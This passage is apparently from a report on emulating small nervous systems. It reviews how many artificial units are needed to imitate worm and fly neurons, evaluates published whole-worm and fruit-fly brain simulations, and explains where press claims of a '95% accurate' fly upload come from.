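Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the convolutional network needed its millions of weights because its design suited the task badly. It has to reread recent input at every step, whereas a real neuron carries traces of its past in voltages and chemical concentrations that fade at different speeds. They built a model neuron, the ELM, with several memories of this kind:

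*m*(*t*) = κ *m*(*t* − Δ*t*) + λ(1 − κ) Δ*m*(*t*),  κ = e^(−Δ*t*/τ)

Each memory *m* keeps a fraction κ of its last value and adds an update Δ*m*. A small network computes this update from the synaptic input and the other memories. The constant λ scales the update, and τ sets how long the memory lasts. If τ is 25 ms, about 37% of a memory remains after 25 ms.

On the same rat cell, the ELM passed the 0.991 mark with about 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with roughly 10 million for the convolutional network. A version that first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, to imitate dendritic branches, needed 5,329. It has 15 memories, 30 hidden units and 45 branch sums, which makes 90 elements, or 45 without the branch sums, which only add. This reduction in parameters depends on knowing which synapses are neighbours, and performance fell when Spieler and colleagues ignored that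 information.

They also trained a single LIF neuron on the data. It scored 0.912, and giving it a threshold that adapts to recent firing didn't help.

| Cell to imitate | What imitated it | Size | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron | One-layer network | 1 hidden unit | 0.997 |
| Rat layer 5 cell, no NMDA receptors | One-layer network | 128 hidden units | 0.991 |
| Rat layer 5 cell | Seven-layer convolutional network | 896 hidden units | 0.991 |
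| Rat layer 5 cell | ELM with branches | 90 elements | 0.992 |
| Rat layer 5 cell | LIF neuron | 1 unit | 0.912 |

More recently, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, measured how well the same network design, three layers of 128 units, could imitate each of 12 rat and 12 human pyramidal cells. The fit was worse for the human cells, partly because of their steeper NMDA response. The best single predictor of difficulty was the total surface area of the dendrites, which accounted for 74% of the variation. The scores released with the final paper, in *FCI neuron TCNs* (2026), are about 0.997 for the rat cells and 0.993 to 0.996 for the human ones. The rat set includes a version of the layer 5 cell that had earlier needed seven layers, this time modelled with passive dendrites, so changing the detailed model of a cell can change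 the size of network needed to imitate it.

The best replacement may also combine simple and detailed parts. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) describes a one-compartment cell in which a small neural network supplies the current that would have flowed in from the dendrites. This model closely matched the voltage at the cell body of a fully branched hippocampal neuron and ran up to ten times as fast. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) extends one learned model from a single neuron to a genetically defined cell type. If that worked in flies, modellers could fit one network per cell type and reuse it for other neurons of that type.

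The range of conditions in its training data limits how well such a replacement works. The four-unit model of a dendritic branch handled orderly sequences of input after training on random ones, but the survey *Single-Entity Spiking Neuron Models* (2026) lists input outside the training data as an unsolved problem for artificial networks that imitate neurons. A network trained to imitate a neuron in a rested animal might fail once hunger or injury changed the animal's chemistry.

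### What a cell can do and what it usually does

The detailed cell can do things that one simple unit cannot. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) reports a method for adjusting the strength and position of every synapse on a modelled rat layer 5 cell until the cell performs a chosen task. The cell learned to classify images and sounds, and clearly outperformed a LIF neuron at both. It also solved 10-bit parity, which means judging whether an odd number of ten inputs are on. No unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold can do this, because switching any one input reverses the right answer. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed the dendrites' nonlinear mechanisms or collapsed the branches.

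But neurons in a living animal may rarely do anything so complex. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (Lynn, 2025) modelled each neuron in recordings from several brain regions and species as a single unit that responds to each input separately and ignores combinations. These one-unit models explained most of the variability in the neurons' activity. Lynn concludes that simple artificial models describe most neurons, "despite intricate biophysical details".

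The two results are compatible. A cell may be able to compute parity even if its ordinary input never requires it to. Lynn's models also only had to explain most of the variability in activity, which is easier than predicting each spike to the millisecond from the input to every synapse on the cell. One unit per neuron seems about right for many cells by that looser standard, but it is far too few to predict the rat cell's spikes so precisely.

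### Worm neurons

A typical worm neuron is probably easier to imitate than a rat pyramidal cell. Its dendrites, where it has any, are tiny. The worm has about 5,000 chemical synapses among 302 neurons, so each neuron receives about 17 on average, while the rat model had 1,278 input channels. A worm neuron therefore has far fewer combinations of inputs to respond to.

Leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) units are badly suited to representing graded potentials. A LIF unit that fires 50 times a second produces, on average, one spike in 20 ms, which gives very little information about a voltage that could take any value. A hundred such units firing independently and at random produce about 100 spikes in that time, give or take 10, so together they can represent the voltage to within about 10%. Getting to 1% would take 10,000 units. More regular firing would reduce these numbers, but a single leaky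 unit without the threshold can pass the voltage on directly. A worm neuron that uses graded potentials might therefore need one unit or a hundred, depending on whether the units may send graded signals.

Not every worm neuron is graded, though. Liu, Kidd and colleagues reported in 2018 that AWA, a smell-sensing neuron, fires all-or-none spikes carried by calcium. A graded unit would need an extra mechanism to reproduce these spikes, so no single type of simple unit suits the whole animal.

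Even a small neuron can do more than one thing at once. In 2012 Hendricks and colleagues found that separate parts of the interneuron RIA track the worm's head movements toward its back and toward its belly. A model that gives RIA a single voltage would blend these two signals, so a faithful model would need at least two units for that cell.

### Fly neurons

A single-voltage unit loses little when it stands in for an electrically compact neuron, meaning one whose voltage is nearly the same throughout the cell. The best-known test in fly neurons, *Signal propagation in Drosophila central neurons* (Gouwens and Wilson, 2009), found that projection neurons, which carry smell information deeper into the brain, aren't compact despite their small size. Gouwens and Wilson recorded from these neurons and built compartmental models of them. In the simulations, input to one dendritic branch spread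 poorly to the rest of the cell. The model could reproduce the size of real responses only when each incoming connection consisted of dozens of release sites scattered over many branches. If every input reaches most of the dendrites in this way, its exact position matters less, and one voltage may be a decent approximation even though the cell isn't compact.

Some fly neurons do combine inputs in a way that simple addition misses. Groschner and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, recorded from T4 cells, which detect the motion of bright edges. A T4 cell responds most when excitation arrives at the same moment as a standing inhibition lifts, and the combined response is much larger than the sum of the separate ones. The inhibition works by opening channels that let current leak out, so lifting it makes the cell more sensitive to whatever else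 arrives:

*V* = 60 × *g*ₑ / (*g*ₑ + *g*ᵢ + *g*ₗ)

*V* is the voltage above rest in millivolts, and the three conductances are those of the excitatory synapse, the inhibitory synapse and the leak. For illustration, suppose *g*ₗ is 1 and the standing inhibition *g*ᵢ is 4. Excitation of strength 1 alone then gives 10 mV. Removing the inhibition alone has no effect, because there is no excitation to raise the voltage. Doing both gives 30 mV, three times the sum of the separate effects.

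A LIF unit with fixed weights can't multiply in this way, so a modeller using only such units would need several for each T4 cell. But a single compartment with realistic synapses can do the multiplication without branches or voltage-gated channels.

We also can't safely assume that NMDA receptors add as many units to a model of a fly neuron as they do to a model of a rat neuron. Flies have NMDA receptors too, but the main excitatory transmitter in their brains is acetylcholine, whereas in the mammalian cortex it is glutamate, which acts on NMDA receptors. This is a reason to expect a multiplier well below 1,000 for most fly neurons, though it is not a measurement. The link between a neuron's dendritic area and how hard it is to imitate comes from 24 mammalian pyramidal cells, which is weak evidence about insects.

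### From neurons to units

Despite these doubts, people apply the rat figure to other animals. St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, took it as a reason to think that comparisons with artificial networks had probably underestimated the computing power of animal brains. At 1,000 units per neuron, the worm would need 302,000 units and the fly's brain 139 million. The table gives the totals for smaller multipliers.

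| | 1 unit per neuron | 10 units per neuron | 100 units per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 302 neurons | 302 | 3,020 | 30,200 |
| Fly brain, 139,000 neurons | 139,000 | 1.39 million | 13.9 million |

Each total is an upper bound only if the assumed number of units per neuron is enough. If ten units can imitate any neuron in the worm accurately enough, then 3,020 units are enough for all of them. Nobody has shown that ten are enough, and if they are, fewer might be too. The totals also leave out neuromodulators, which the modeller would have to add separately.

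A single multiplier is a simplification because the number of units needed varies with the type of cell. If 90% of the fly's 139,000 neurons needed one unit each and the other 10% needed ten, the total would be 264,100, or 1.9 units per neuron. If instead a thousand neurons needed 100 units each and the rest needed one, the total would be 238,000, or about 1.7 units per neuron.

Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion LIF neurons, far more than the largest total in the table. So if simple units turn out to be inadequate for a fly, it is probably not because a computer can't simulate enough of them.

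### Fewer units than neurons

Some tasks can be done with fewer artificial neurons than a small animal has. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner et al., 2020) describes a controller trained to keep a car in its lane with 19 neurons and 253 synapses, about a sixteenth as many neurons as a worm has. Its layout is modelled on the worm's, with signals passing from sensory neurons through interneurons and command neurons to a single motor neuron, which sets the steering.

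The 19-neuron controller relied on a convolutional network with far more units, which first reduced each camera image to 32 features. The controller's neurons were also more capable than LIF units, with graded signals and synapses whose effect depends on voltage. The controller only steers, while a worm has to find food, avoid harm, mate and lay eggs with the same 302 cells. The result shows that a small circuit can handle one well-defined job after another system has prepared its input, but it gives no reason to think that 19 units could replace a worm's nervous system.

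An animal may also have more neurons than any one of its tasks requires, because evolved circuits are made of cells that grow, fail and serve several purposes. A programmer working on the same task has none of these constraints. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues that relatively few biological details may determine which algorithm a brain's neurons carry out, though it acknowledges that this is unlikely to be true everywhere. If so, a modeller could leave out a lot of biology and still get the algorithm right.

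### What it means to match an animal

The number of units needed depends on what the simulation is meant to match. The strictest aim is to match the activity of every neuron, meaning its spikes or, for most of the worm's neurons, its graded voltage. The single-cell experiments are relevant to this aim, which normally requires at least one unit per neuron. How many more it requires depends on the cell and on how much error is acceptable. A simulation that gets the firing rates right but the timing wrong might be accurate enough for some purposes but not others.

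A modeller could instead try to match what each circuit does. A simulated motion detector would have to respond most strongly to the same direction of edge motion as the fly's T4 cells, and a simulated mushroom body would have to learn the same associations between smells and rewards. The units need not correspond to particular neurons, so one unit might replace a group of cells that always act together, or a dozen might be needed to reproduce one complex cell. There is no general ratio of units to neurons, because the ratio depends on how much redundancy the circuit contains.

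The loosest aim is to match only behaviour, so that the simulated animal turns, feeds and flees when the real one would, by whatever means the program uses. A simulation with this aim can use far fewer units than the animal has neurons, as the steering controller did, although nobody knows how few would be enough for everything a worm or a fly does.

A simulation that matched every neuron's activity under all conditions would also match the circuits, and would match the behaviour too if it had an accurate body and surroundings. But a simulation can match behaviour without matching the circuits or the individual neurons. Only matching the neurons or the circuits comes close to emulation. A claim that some number of units "matches a fly" can therefore be true of the fly's behaviour even if the units don't match its brain.

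## What does it take to reproduce the nervous system of a nematode?

Neuroscientists have had a wiring diagram of the worm since 1986, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that ordinary consumer hardware can run a model of all its neurons. Yet nobody has built a simulation that reproduces the animal's whole range of behaviour, let alone the activity of every neuron. The existing models each reproduce one or two behaviours, such as crawling towards a smell, and their builders had to estimate most of the numbers that determine how the neurons respond.

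### What the wiring diagram leaves out

A wiring diagram shows that one neuron contacts another, but often not whether the contact excites or inhibits. RIM, a neuron associated with reversing, has synapses onto AVB, which drives forward crawling. These synapses help to keep the worm in reverse if they inhibit AVB, but help to end the reversal if they excite it. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (Morrison and Young, 2025) cites one study supporting excitation and another supporting inhibition. Many connections in the locomotion circuit also combine excitatory and inhibitory pairs of transmitter and receptor, so a single sign, excitatory or inhibitory, may not describe them well. If the signs of 20 connections were uncertain, a modeller would have about a million combinations to choose from.

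The diagram also doesn't show the cells' electrical properties. An experimenter has to cut through the worm's tough outer layer, hold the animal still and attach an electrode to a single neuron to measure them. A worm simulation researcher wrote in the magazine Asterisk (2025) that the practical limit is about three neurons at once. Modellers therefore have good recordings from a few cells and use them to guess the properties of the rest.

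White's team assembled the list of connections from five worms, so even that list doesn't describe any one animal. Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Worms still behave much alike, which suggests that many of these connections matter little for behaviour, though nobody knows which. The list also leaves out signals that travel outside synapses.

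### From 1991 to OpenWorm

Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a biophysical model of worm locomotion in 1991. Two groups, one in Oregon and one in Japan, announced more ambitious models later in the decade but never built them. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University simulated the worm's motor circuits well enough for the model to respond to a poke on the head. According to Asterisk, the team knew the wiring but not the properties of the connections, so it used machine learning to find values for them that made the simulated worm respond as a real one would. Many other sets of values would presumably have worked too, so the correct response is only weak evidence that the team's values match those of a real worm.

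OpenWorm began on 1 January 2010, when the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a New Year's resolution to simulate the whole worm brain. By early 2011 he and the neuroscientist Stephen Larson had put together a team. Around the same time, David Dalrymple started Nemaload at MIT. He planned to stimulate the neurons of living worms with light thousands of times and work out from the responses how each neuron behaves. In 2011 he wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020, but he abandoned the project the next year. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the failures of this period mainly to immature tools. For instance, researchers using microscopes kept losing track of which neuron was which because the worm bends constantly.

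### OpenWorm's c302

*OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulation built from modules, so that researchers can replace one part when better data arrive. The nervous system module, c302, is a program that turns the connectome into a working network at the level of detail the user chooses. Each neuron can be an integrate-and-fire unit or can have Hodgkin–Huxley ion channels and several compartments.

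Modeling the cells in detail leaves the gaps in the wiring diagram unfilled and requires more parameter values. Experimenters have recorded only a small subset of the worm's ion channels, so OpenWorm takes many of its values from related channels in other animals.

*OpenWorm: overview and recent advances* (2018) describes Sibernetic, which takes the network's output and simulates the worm's soft body in a fluid or gel. The simulated worm can crawl. But in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed, the neurons sent signals to the body but received none back, so they had no information about how the body was bending. That simulated worm couldn't follow smells, find a preferred temperature or learn.

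*Dynamic Worm* (Shlizerman and Kim, 2019) models 279 neurons, leaving out those in the pharynx. The neurons move a simulated body, and forces on the body change the neurons' activity in turn. Shlizerman and Kim could produce typical crawling by injecting current into sensory neurons and interneurons, and by pushing on the body.

### All 302 neurons on a chip

In 2026, Rosen and colleagues ran a worm network from c302 on the Loihi 2 chip. The network had 302 leaky integrate-and-fire units and 3,119 connections, with weights taken from anatomical counts. The team stimulated PLML and PLMR, two neurons that detect touch near the tail, for 300 milliseconds.

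Those two neurons each fired about 63 times a second in the reference simulation, or roughly 19 times over the run. No other neuron fired. On the chip, 16 others showed some change in voltage, and the remaining 284 stayed at rest. A LIF unit on the chip affects other units only by spiking, so the signal went no further than the touch neurons' direct partners. In a living worm, most neurons could have passed on a graded change in voltage.

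Rosen and colleagues left out the muscles, so the model couldn't move. They tuned its decay rates and input strengths to match a simulation of the same network in the program NEURON, and they judged it against that simulation. Their work shows that one chip can hold a network of this size with room to spare, but they didn't test whether the network behaves like a worm.

### BAAIWorm

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in December 2024, models fewer neurons in far more detail. The preprint, *MetaWorm*, presents it as the first data-driven model to join the worm's brain to its body and surroundings. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it includes 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, with 14 types of ion channel. Zhao's team checked its cell models against electrode recordings from five representative neurons and assigned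 parameters to the other 131 by grouping them with cells of similar function.

An optimisation program adjusted the strengths of the connections until the correlations in activity between pairs of simulated neurons roughly matched those measured in real neurons by calcium imaging, which uses a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters an active cell. The team did not strictly require the connections to match the neurotransmitters that the real cells use. The remaining mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1.

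The network drives 96 muscles in a three-dimensional body and receives signals from the simulated surroundings. With this feedback loop, the worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. Removing the neurons' branches, synapses or gap junctions changed the activity of the whole network and impaired forward movement.

The team had fitted the connection strengths with the branches in place, so removing the branches afterwards would probably disrupt the model even if it could have worked without them. A fairer test of whether a worm model needs branching neurons would be to fit an unbranched model from scratch and see whether it could crawl as well.

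BAAIWorm also leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and has only one behaviour. Morrison and Young point out that it swims steadily towards its target, without the irregular switches between forward and backward movement that real worms constantly make.

### Fifteen neurons fitted to recordings

Those switches were what Morrison and Young set out to explain. They simulated 15 neurons that promote forward or backward movement or connect closely with those that do. Another 112 neurons provided input, but the model didn't calculate their activity. It replayed what Atanas and colleagues had recorded from living worms in 2023. For each of the 15 neurons, the model calculates:

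τ d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *f*(*x*ᵢ) + β Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) + Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ max(0, *x*ⱼ)

*x*ᵢ is the neuron's calcium signal, measured in standard deviations from its average. The second term represents gap junctions, which pull connected neurons towards the same level, and the third represents synapses, which act only when the sending neuron is above its average. The first term is what the neuron would do alone:

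*f*(*x*) = −2(*x* + 0.8)(*x* − 0.1)(*x* − 1) + *d*ᵢ

If *d*ᵢ is zero, the neuron has two resting states, at −0.8 and 1. A neuron at 0 drifts down to the low state, and a neuron at 0.2 climbs to the high one. A steady input above about 0.56 pushes the neuron from the low state to the high one, where it stays after the input stops. So a single neuron of this kind can hold a trace of past input indefinitely, which the LIF neuron can't.

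Morrison and Young took the gap-junction weights *W* from the connectome. They estimated the synaptic weights *A* and the offsets *d*ᵢ by linear regression on 22 recordings, then also chose β and τ to fit the data. When they fed in the recorded activity of 112 neurons from one worm, the 15 simulated neurons switched between forward and reverse much as the real ones had. Bouts lasted 12 to 20 seconds on average in both the model and the worm. Without synapses, the clear switches disappeared. Without gap junctions, the switches remained, but neurons in the same group were no longer synchronized.

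The model's success may be due largely to the recorded input. In a living worm, the 15 neurons send signals back to many of the 112, so the recordings may already contain traces of the switches that the model reproduces. With no input, the 15 simulated neurons settle into a constant state. The model also reproduces the switching even though some of its signs contradict published ones. Morrison and Young take this to mean that switching is very robust, but if so, reproducing it is a poor test of whether the signs are correct.

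| Model | Neurons simulated | Type of neuron | Where the values came from | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c302 with Sibernetic | 302 | LIF to multi-compartment | Connectome, partial recordings, other animals | Crawls |
| Rosen and colleagues | 302 | LIF | Connectome, tuned to match another simulation | Passes a touch signal to 16 neurons, no body |
| Shlizerman and Kim | 279 | Network with a body that feeds back | Connectome | Crawls |
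| BAAIWorm | 136 | Multi-compartment | Five recorded cells, fitted to calcium imaging | Zigzags towards a chemical |
| Morrison and Young | 15 | One variable, two resting states | Connectome, fitted to calcium imaging | Switches direction, given recorded input |

The models fitted to recordings cover fewer neurons, largely because the recordings are incomplete. Atanas and colleagues recorded about 150 neurons in the head of each worm, for 16 minutes at a time. Morrison and Young had to omit PVC and DVA, two neurons strongly linked to locomotion, because neither appeared in the data.

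### Signals outside the wiring

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how neurons affect one another in a living worm. They activated neurons one at a time with light and used calcium imaging to see which others responded. This required a strain of worm, described in *TWISP*, in which every neuron carried both a light-sensitive switch and a calcium indicator, and the light for one did not interfere with the other.

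The atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, about a quarter of the 90,902 directed pairs that 302 neurons can form. For each pair, it records whether the response was excitatory or inhibitory, how strong it was and how it changed over time. By testing mutant worms, Randi and colleagues found that signalling outside synapses partly explained why the responses differed from what the wiring suggests. Many of the fast responses depended on dense-core vesicles, the packets in which neurons store neuropeptides, so even a modeller interested only in fast activity can't leave peptides out.

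A modeller can't copy the atlas into a network as a list of weights, because each measured response may combine signals that travelled through synapses, gap junctions and chemicals. But the atlas does provide a hard test for a model. Morrison and Young's model reproduced the switching well but got many of the underlying effects wrong. When they stimulated its 15 neurons one at a time, the forward neurons always inhibited the reversal neurons, whereas in the real worm some of these effects were excitatory. The responses within each group were also too strong and too uniform.

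Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues (2023) mapped the routes that neuropeptides could take. This second connectome is organised into modules and has its own hubs, which are rich in dense-core vesicles and can reach many other neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the worm has around 150 peptide receptors, many of which may respond to several peptides or share a peptide with other receptors. The peptides' effects last from seconds to hours.

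No worm simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides. Adding them wouldn't take much computing. If each of the 461 known peptide–receptor pairs needed a strength and a rate of fading, they would add 922 numbers, far fewer than the connections in the Loihi model. These numbers are hard to measure because experimenters can't yet follow peptides well enough as they act in a living worm.

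### How much recording would be enough?

Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks to predict a worm's neural activity from its recent activity, without modelling the worm's biology. They used calcium recordings from 284 worms, training the networks on the first half of each recording and testing them on the second. Recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, did best. They could predict about 20 to 30 steps ahead, or 14 to 21 seconds.

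In the type of network that improved fastest with more data, each doubling of the training data reduced the error by a factor of about 1.57. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would require 30 times as much data, from roughly 8,400 worms. Thirty times is nearly five doublings, which would cut the error about ninefold, and 180 steps is nine times 20. The estimate therefore seems to assume that the number of steps the networks could predict would grow in exact proportion to the reduction in error, and that the trend would continue well beyond the data anyone has.

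Even if it did, a state such as hunger lasts much longer than two minutes. The networks also predict activity without taking into account what the worm senses or does. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed the more direct approach of systematically disturbing the neurons until the input and output of every one is known. They expect this to take thousands of hours of experiments. The results would give a modeller information that the wiring diagram lacks, including the combined effect of signals that no microscope can show.

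### Hunger, arousal and learning from harm

Some of these models respond to threats. In a real worm, the sensory neuron ASH detects noxious chemicals and touch on the nose, and triggers a retreat. When Morrison and Young switched on ASH in an earlier version of their model, which they described in *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025), reversals became longer and more frequent. But when they switched on OLQ, a neuron that helps the real worm avoid touches to its nose, the simulated worm went forward for much longer. Both results follow from the connections the model happens to include, and the correct one, from ASH, is a simple avoidance response.

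Atanas and colleagues found that a heat shock makes worms reverse more, even after the shock ends. Morrison and Young imitated the shock by altering the activity of seven neurons that respond to heat. This increased reversals, but only while the disturbance lasted. Morrison and Young point out that a real heat shock affects many more neurons. We don't know whether the lasting state that follows a real shock feels like anything to the worm, but it is a better candidate for distress than a reversal that ends with the stimulus.

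The models have no hunger or arousal of their own. Worms sometimes roam widely and sometimes dwell in a small area. The 15-neuron model can imitate both behaviors, but only when it receives recordings from a worm that was already in a suitable state. Flavell and colleagues showed in 2013 that in living worms, serotonin prolongs dwelling and a neuropeptide called PDF prolongs roaming. Sawin and colleagues found in 2000 that dopamine slows worms when they reach food, and that serotonin slows starved worms further.

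None of the models in the table has a variable for hunger or for the level of dopamine or serotonin. Morrison and Young's model includes the CEP neurons, which release dopamine in a real worm, and one of them is among the cells that most strongly promote forward movement in the model. But the model simulates them like any other cell, so they directly affect only the cells they connect to and have no lasting chemical effect. Without a variable for hunger, a model also can't reproduce how a starved worm's priorities change, even if it contains the five-neuron circuit that worms use to weigh food against danger. Real worms also enter a sleep-like state after stress, in which they respond less to everything, and none of these models simulates that state.

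Worms also learn to avoid chemicals and temperatures that they have associated with bad experiences. In the models fitted to recordings, and in the network on the Loihi chip, the connection strengths stay fixed throughout a run, so a simulated injury would not change them. In a real animal, learning can change both the synapses and the threshold at which a neuron responds, according to Asterisk. A modeller could add a rule that strengthens avoidance after damage, as in the three-unit toy model. But unless experimenters first find out which connections change in the worm and what triggers the change, the modeller would be inventing the rule, and the resulting avoidance would be little evidence of how the worm responds to harm.

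## What does it take to reproduce the brain of a fruit fly?

The adult fruit fly's brain has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm's whole nervous system, but the best-known simulation of it is simpler than most worm models. Its builders checked 164 of its predictions against living flies. Most of the predictions were correct, but they covered only a few feeding and grooming responses. In 2026 a company gave the model a virtual body and incorrectly announced that it had uploaded a fly.

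### A whole brain with one free number

In 2019, *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* described a spiking network of 20,089 fly neurons, with connections predicted from images of the cells. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, had a real wiring diagram to work from. They used an early release of FlyWire, the connectome that Dorkenwald and colleagues describe, and turned its 127,400 neurons into LIF units. Every unit obeys the same two equations:

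d*v*ᵢ/d*t* = (*g*ᵢ − (*v*ᵢ − *V*ᵣₑₛₜ)) / *T*

d*g*ᵢ/d*t* = −*g*ᵢ / τ

Here *v*ᵢ is the voltage of neuron *i* and *g*ᵢ is its synaptic input. When another neuron spikes, it raises *g*ᵢ by a constant, *W*, times the number of synapses between the two, or lowers it by that amount if the spiking neuron is inhibitory. The input then fades with a time constant τ of 5 ms, while the voltage follows it with a time constant *T* of 20 ms. A neuron rests at −52 mV, fires at −45 mV, and then returns to rest and stays there for 2.2 ms. Its spike reaches other neurons after 1.8 ms.

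Shiu's team took all these values from earlier recordings and models of flies. They adjusted only *W*, setting it at 0.275 mV so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a feeding motor neuron at about 80% of its maximum rate.

With these values, a single spike through a single synapse raises the voltage by about 0.04 mV. A resting neuron is 7 mV below its threshold, so one spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make it fire. An input neuron that fires 100 times a second would need about 50 synapses to do the same. Activity therefore spreads only along strong connections or where many inputs converge. Even when the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second, only 455 of the 127,400 simulated neurons fired.

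Shiu and colleagues determined whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory using predictions from software that identifies a synapse's likely neurotransmitter from microscope images. They treated a neuron as inhibitory if most of its synapses appeared to use GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise. They therefore treated the neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, about 7% of the total, as ordinary excitatory cells.

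Glutamate can excite or inhibit in flies, so the team also tried treating it as excitatory. Bitter tastes then no longer suppressed feeding in the model. Other changes mattered less. Raising or lowering *W* by 30%, or the strength of inhibition by 50%, left the predictions 85% to 89% accurate, compared with 91% for the standard version.

### Testing it on feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every simulation. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations. The response therefore depends on the fly's actual wiring, not just on its mix of strong and weak connections.

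The team then activated the 200 most responsive neurons one at a time to see which could drive MN9. They also silenced each one while the sugar neurons were firing to see how much MN9's firing depended on it. In the model, 47 neurons could drive MN9, and for 14 of these, silencing the neuron cut MN9's firing by at least a fifth.

The team tested such predictions in living flies using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. In the largest test, they switched on 106 cell types in turn and watched whether the proboscis extended. The model had predicted that 11 types would extend it, and ten did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did.

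| Prediction | Held in living flies |
|---|---|
| Ten known cell types respond to sugar | 10 of 10 |
| Activating each of those ten drives MN9 | 8 of 10 |
| Silencing each of five that flies need for feeding on sugar reduces MN9's firing by at least a fifth | 3 of 5 |
| Activating a cell type does or doesn't extend the proboscis | 101 of 106 |
| Silencing a neuron does or doesn't reduce the response to water | 9 of 11 |

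The score of 101 out of 106 makes the model look better than it is, because most of the cell types have no effect on the proboscis. Always predicting "no effect" would have scored 92. More impressively, the model found 10 of the 14 types that do have an effect, with only one false alarm.

The model also predicted that taste neurons labelled by the receptor Ir94e, which biologists had previously linked to attraction to low salt, would suppress feeding. In the model, bitter-sensing neurons could completely stop the response to strong sugar, but the Ir94e neurons could not. Living flies behaved the same way when Shiu's team activated each group with light.

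To study grooming, the team activated 147 touch-sensitive neurons from the antennae in the model. This activated members of every cell type that biologists had already placed in the antennal grooming circuit. Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to one of these cells, aBN1, through 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model predicted that only the first group would activate aBN1 strongly, and calcium imaging confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's effect, but nobody had tested that explanation in a fly.

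The model's failures also suggest what it is missing. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, probably by inhibiting an inhibitory neuron and so releasing the cells it held back. The model doesn't reproduce this effect. Its neurons are all silent until something excites them, so there is no ongoing inhibition to lift. Another cell type, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model. When Shiu and colleagues disrupted neuropeptide processing in Usnea, they impaired feeding, just as silencing the cell did. This suggests that Usnea signals with a peptide, and the model has no peptides.

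### Where the "95% accuracy" comes from

Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 2024 model's 164 predictions held, or 84% without the 106 from the optogenetic test. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* gives the higher figure of 95% accuracy in predicting motor behaviour. Human Progress' *The First Multi Behavior Brain Upload* also gives 95%, in a passage from the newsletter *The Innermost Loop*.

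The 95% may come from that test, since 101 out of 106 is 95.3%, though neither article explains the number. The paper also gives figures of 95% for how often altered versions of the model agreed with the standard one, but those measure robustness, not accuracy.

Most of these percentages give the share of correct yes-or-no predictions about particular neurons, such as whether activating one moves the proboscis. None measures how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces. A model could get all 164 predictions right and still be unable to fly, court a mate or remember a smell.

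### How far wiring fixes activity

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 64 types of visual neuron, tens of thousands of cells in all, using wiring from the connectome. They trained the unknown cell properties until the network could detect motion in video. According to Shiu and colleagues, this kind of model has 734 adjustable values, while their own has one.

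Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that the trained network's activity matched real recordings across dozens of experiments. Srini Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told Michigan Public (2024) that researchers can now start with a guess about how the fly brain works before anyone makes a measurement.

This method needs a task to train on. Detecting motion is an obvious one for the visual system, but it's much harder to say what a circuit for hunger or alarm does, so training may help least with the circuits that matter most to welfare. The model also repeats a template circuit rather than representing a particular fly, as Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains.

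A connectome can leave activity surprisingly open when the cells' own properties are unknown. Take a single unit that excites itself with weight 0.5 and receives an outside input of 1, so that its activity settles where

*x* = *a*(0.5*x* + 1)

The gain *a* is a property of the cell that no wiring diagram shows. With the same wiring, the activity settles at 2 if *a* is 1 and at 18 if *a* is 1.8, but grows without limit if *a* is 2 or more.

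*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studied how well wiring predicts activity in large networks. A "student" network was trained to imitate a "teacher" that had the same wiring but different cell properties. The shared wiring often did little to constrain the student's activity, but recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could remove most of the ambiguity. If brains behave like these networks, modellers need to record some of a fly's neurons, but not all of them.

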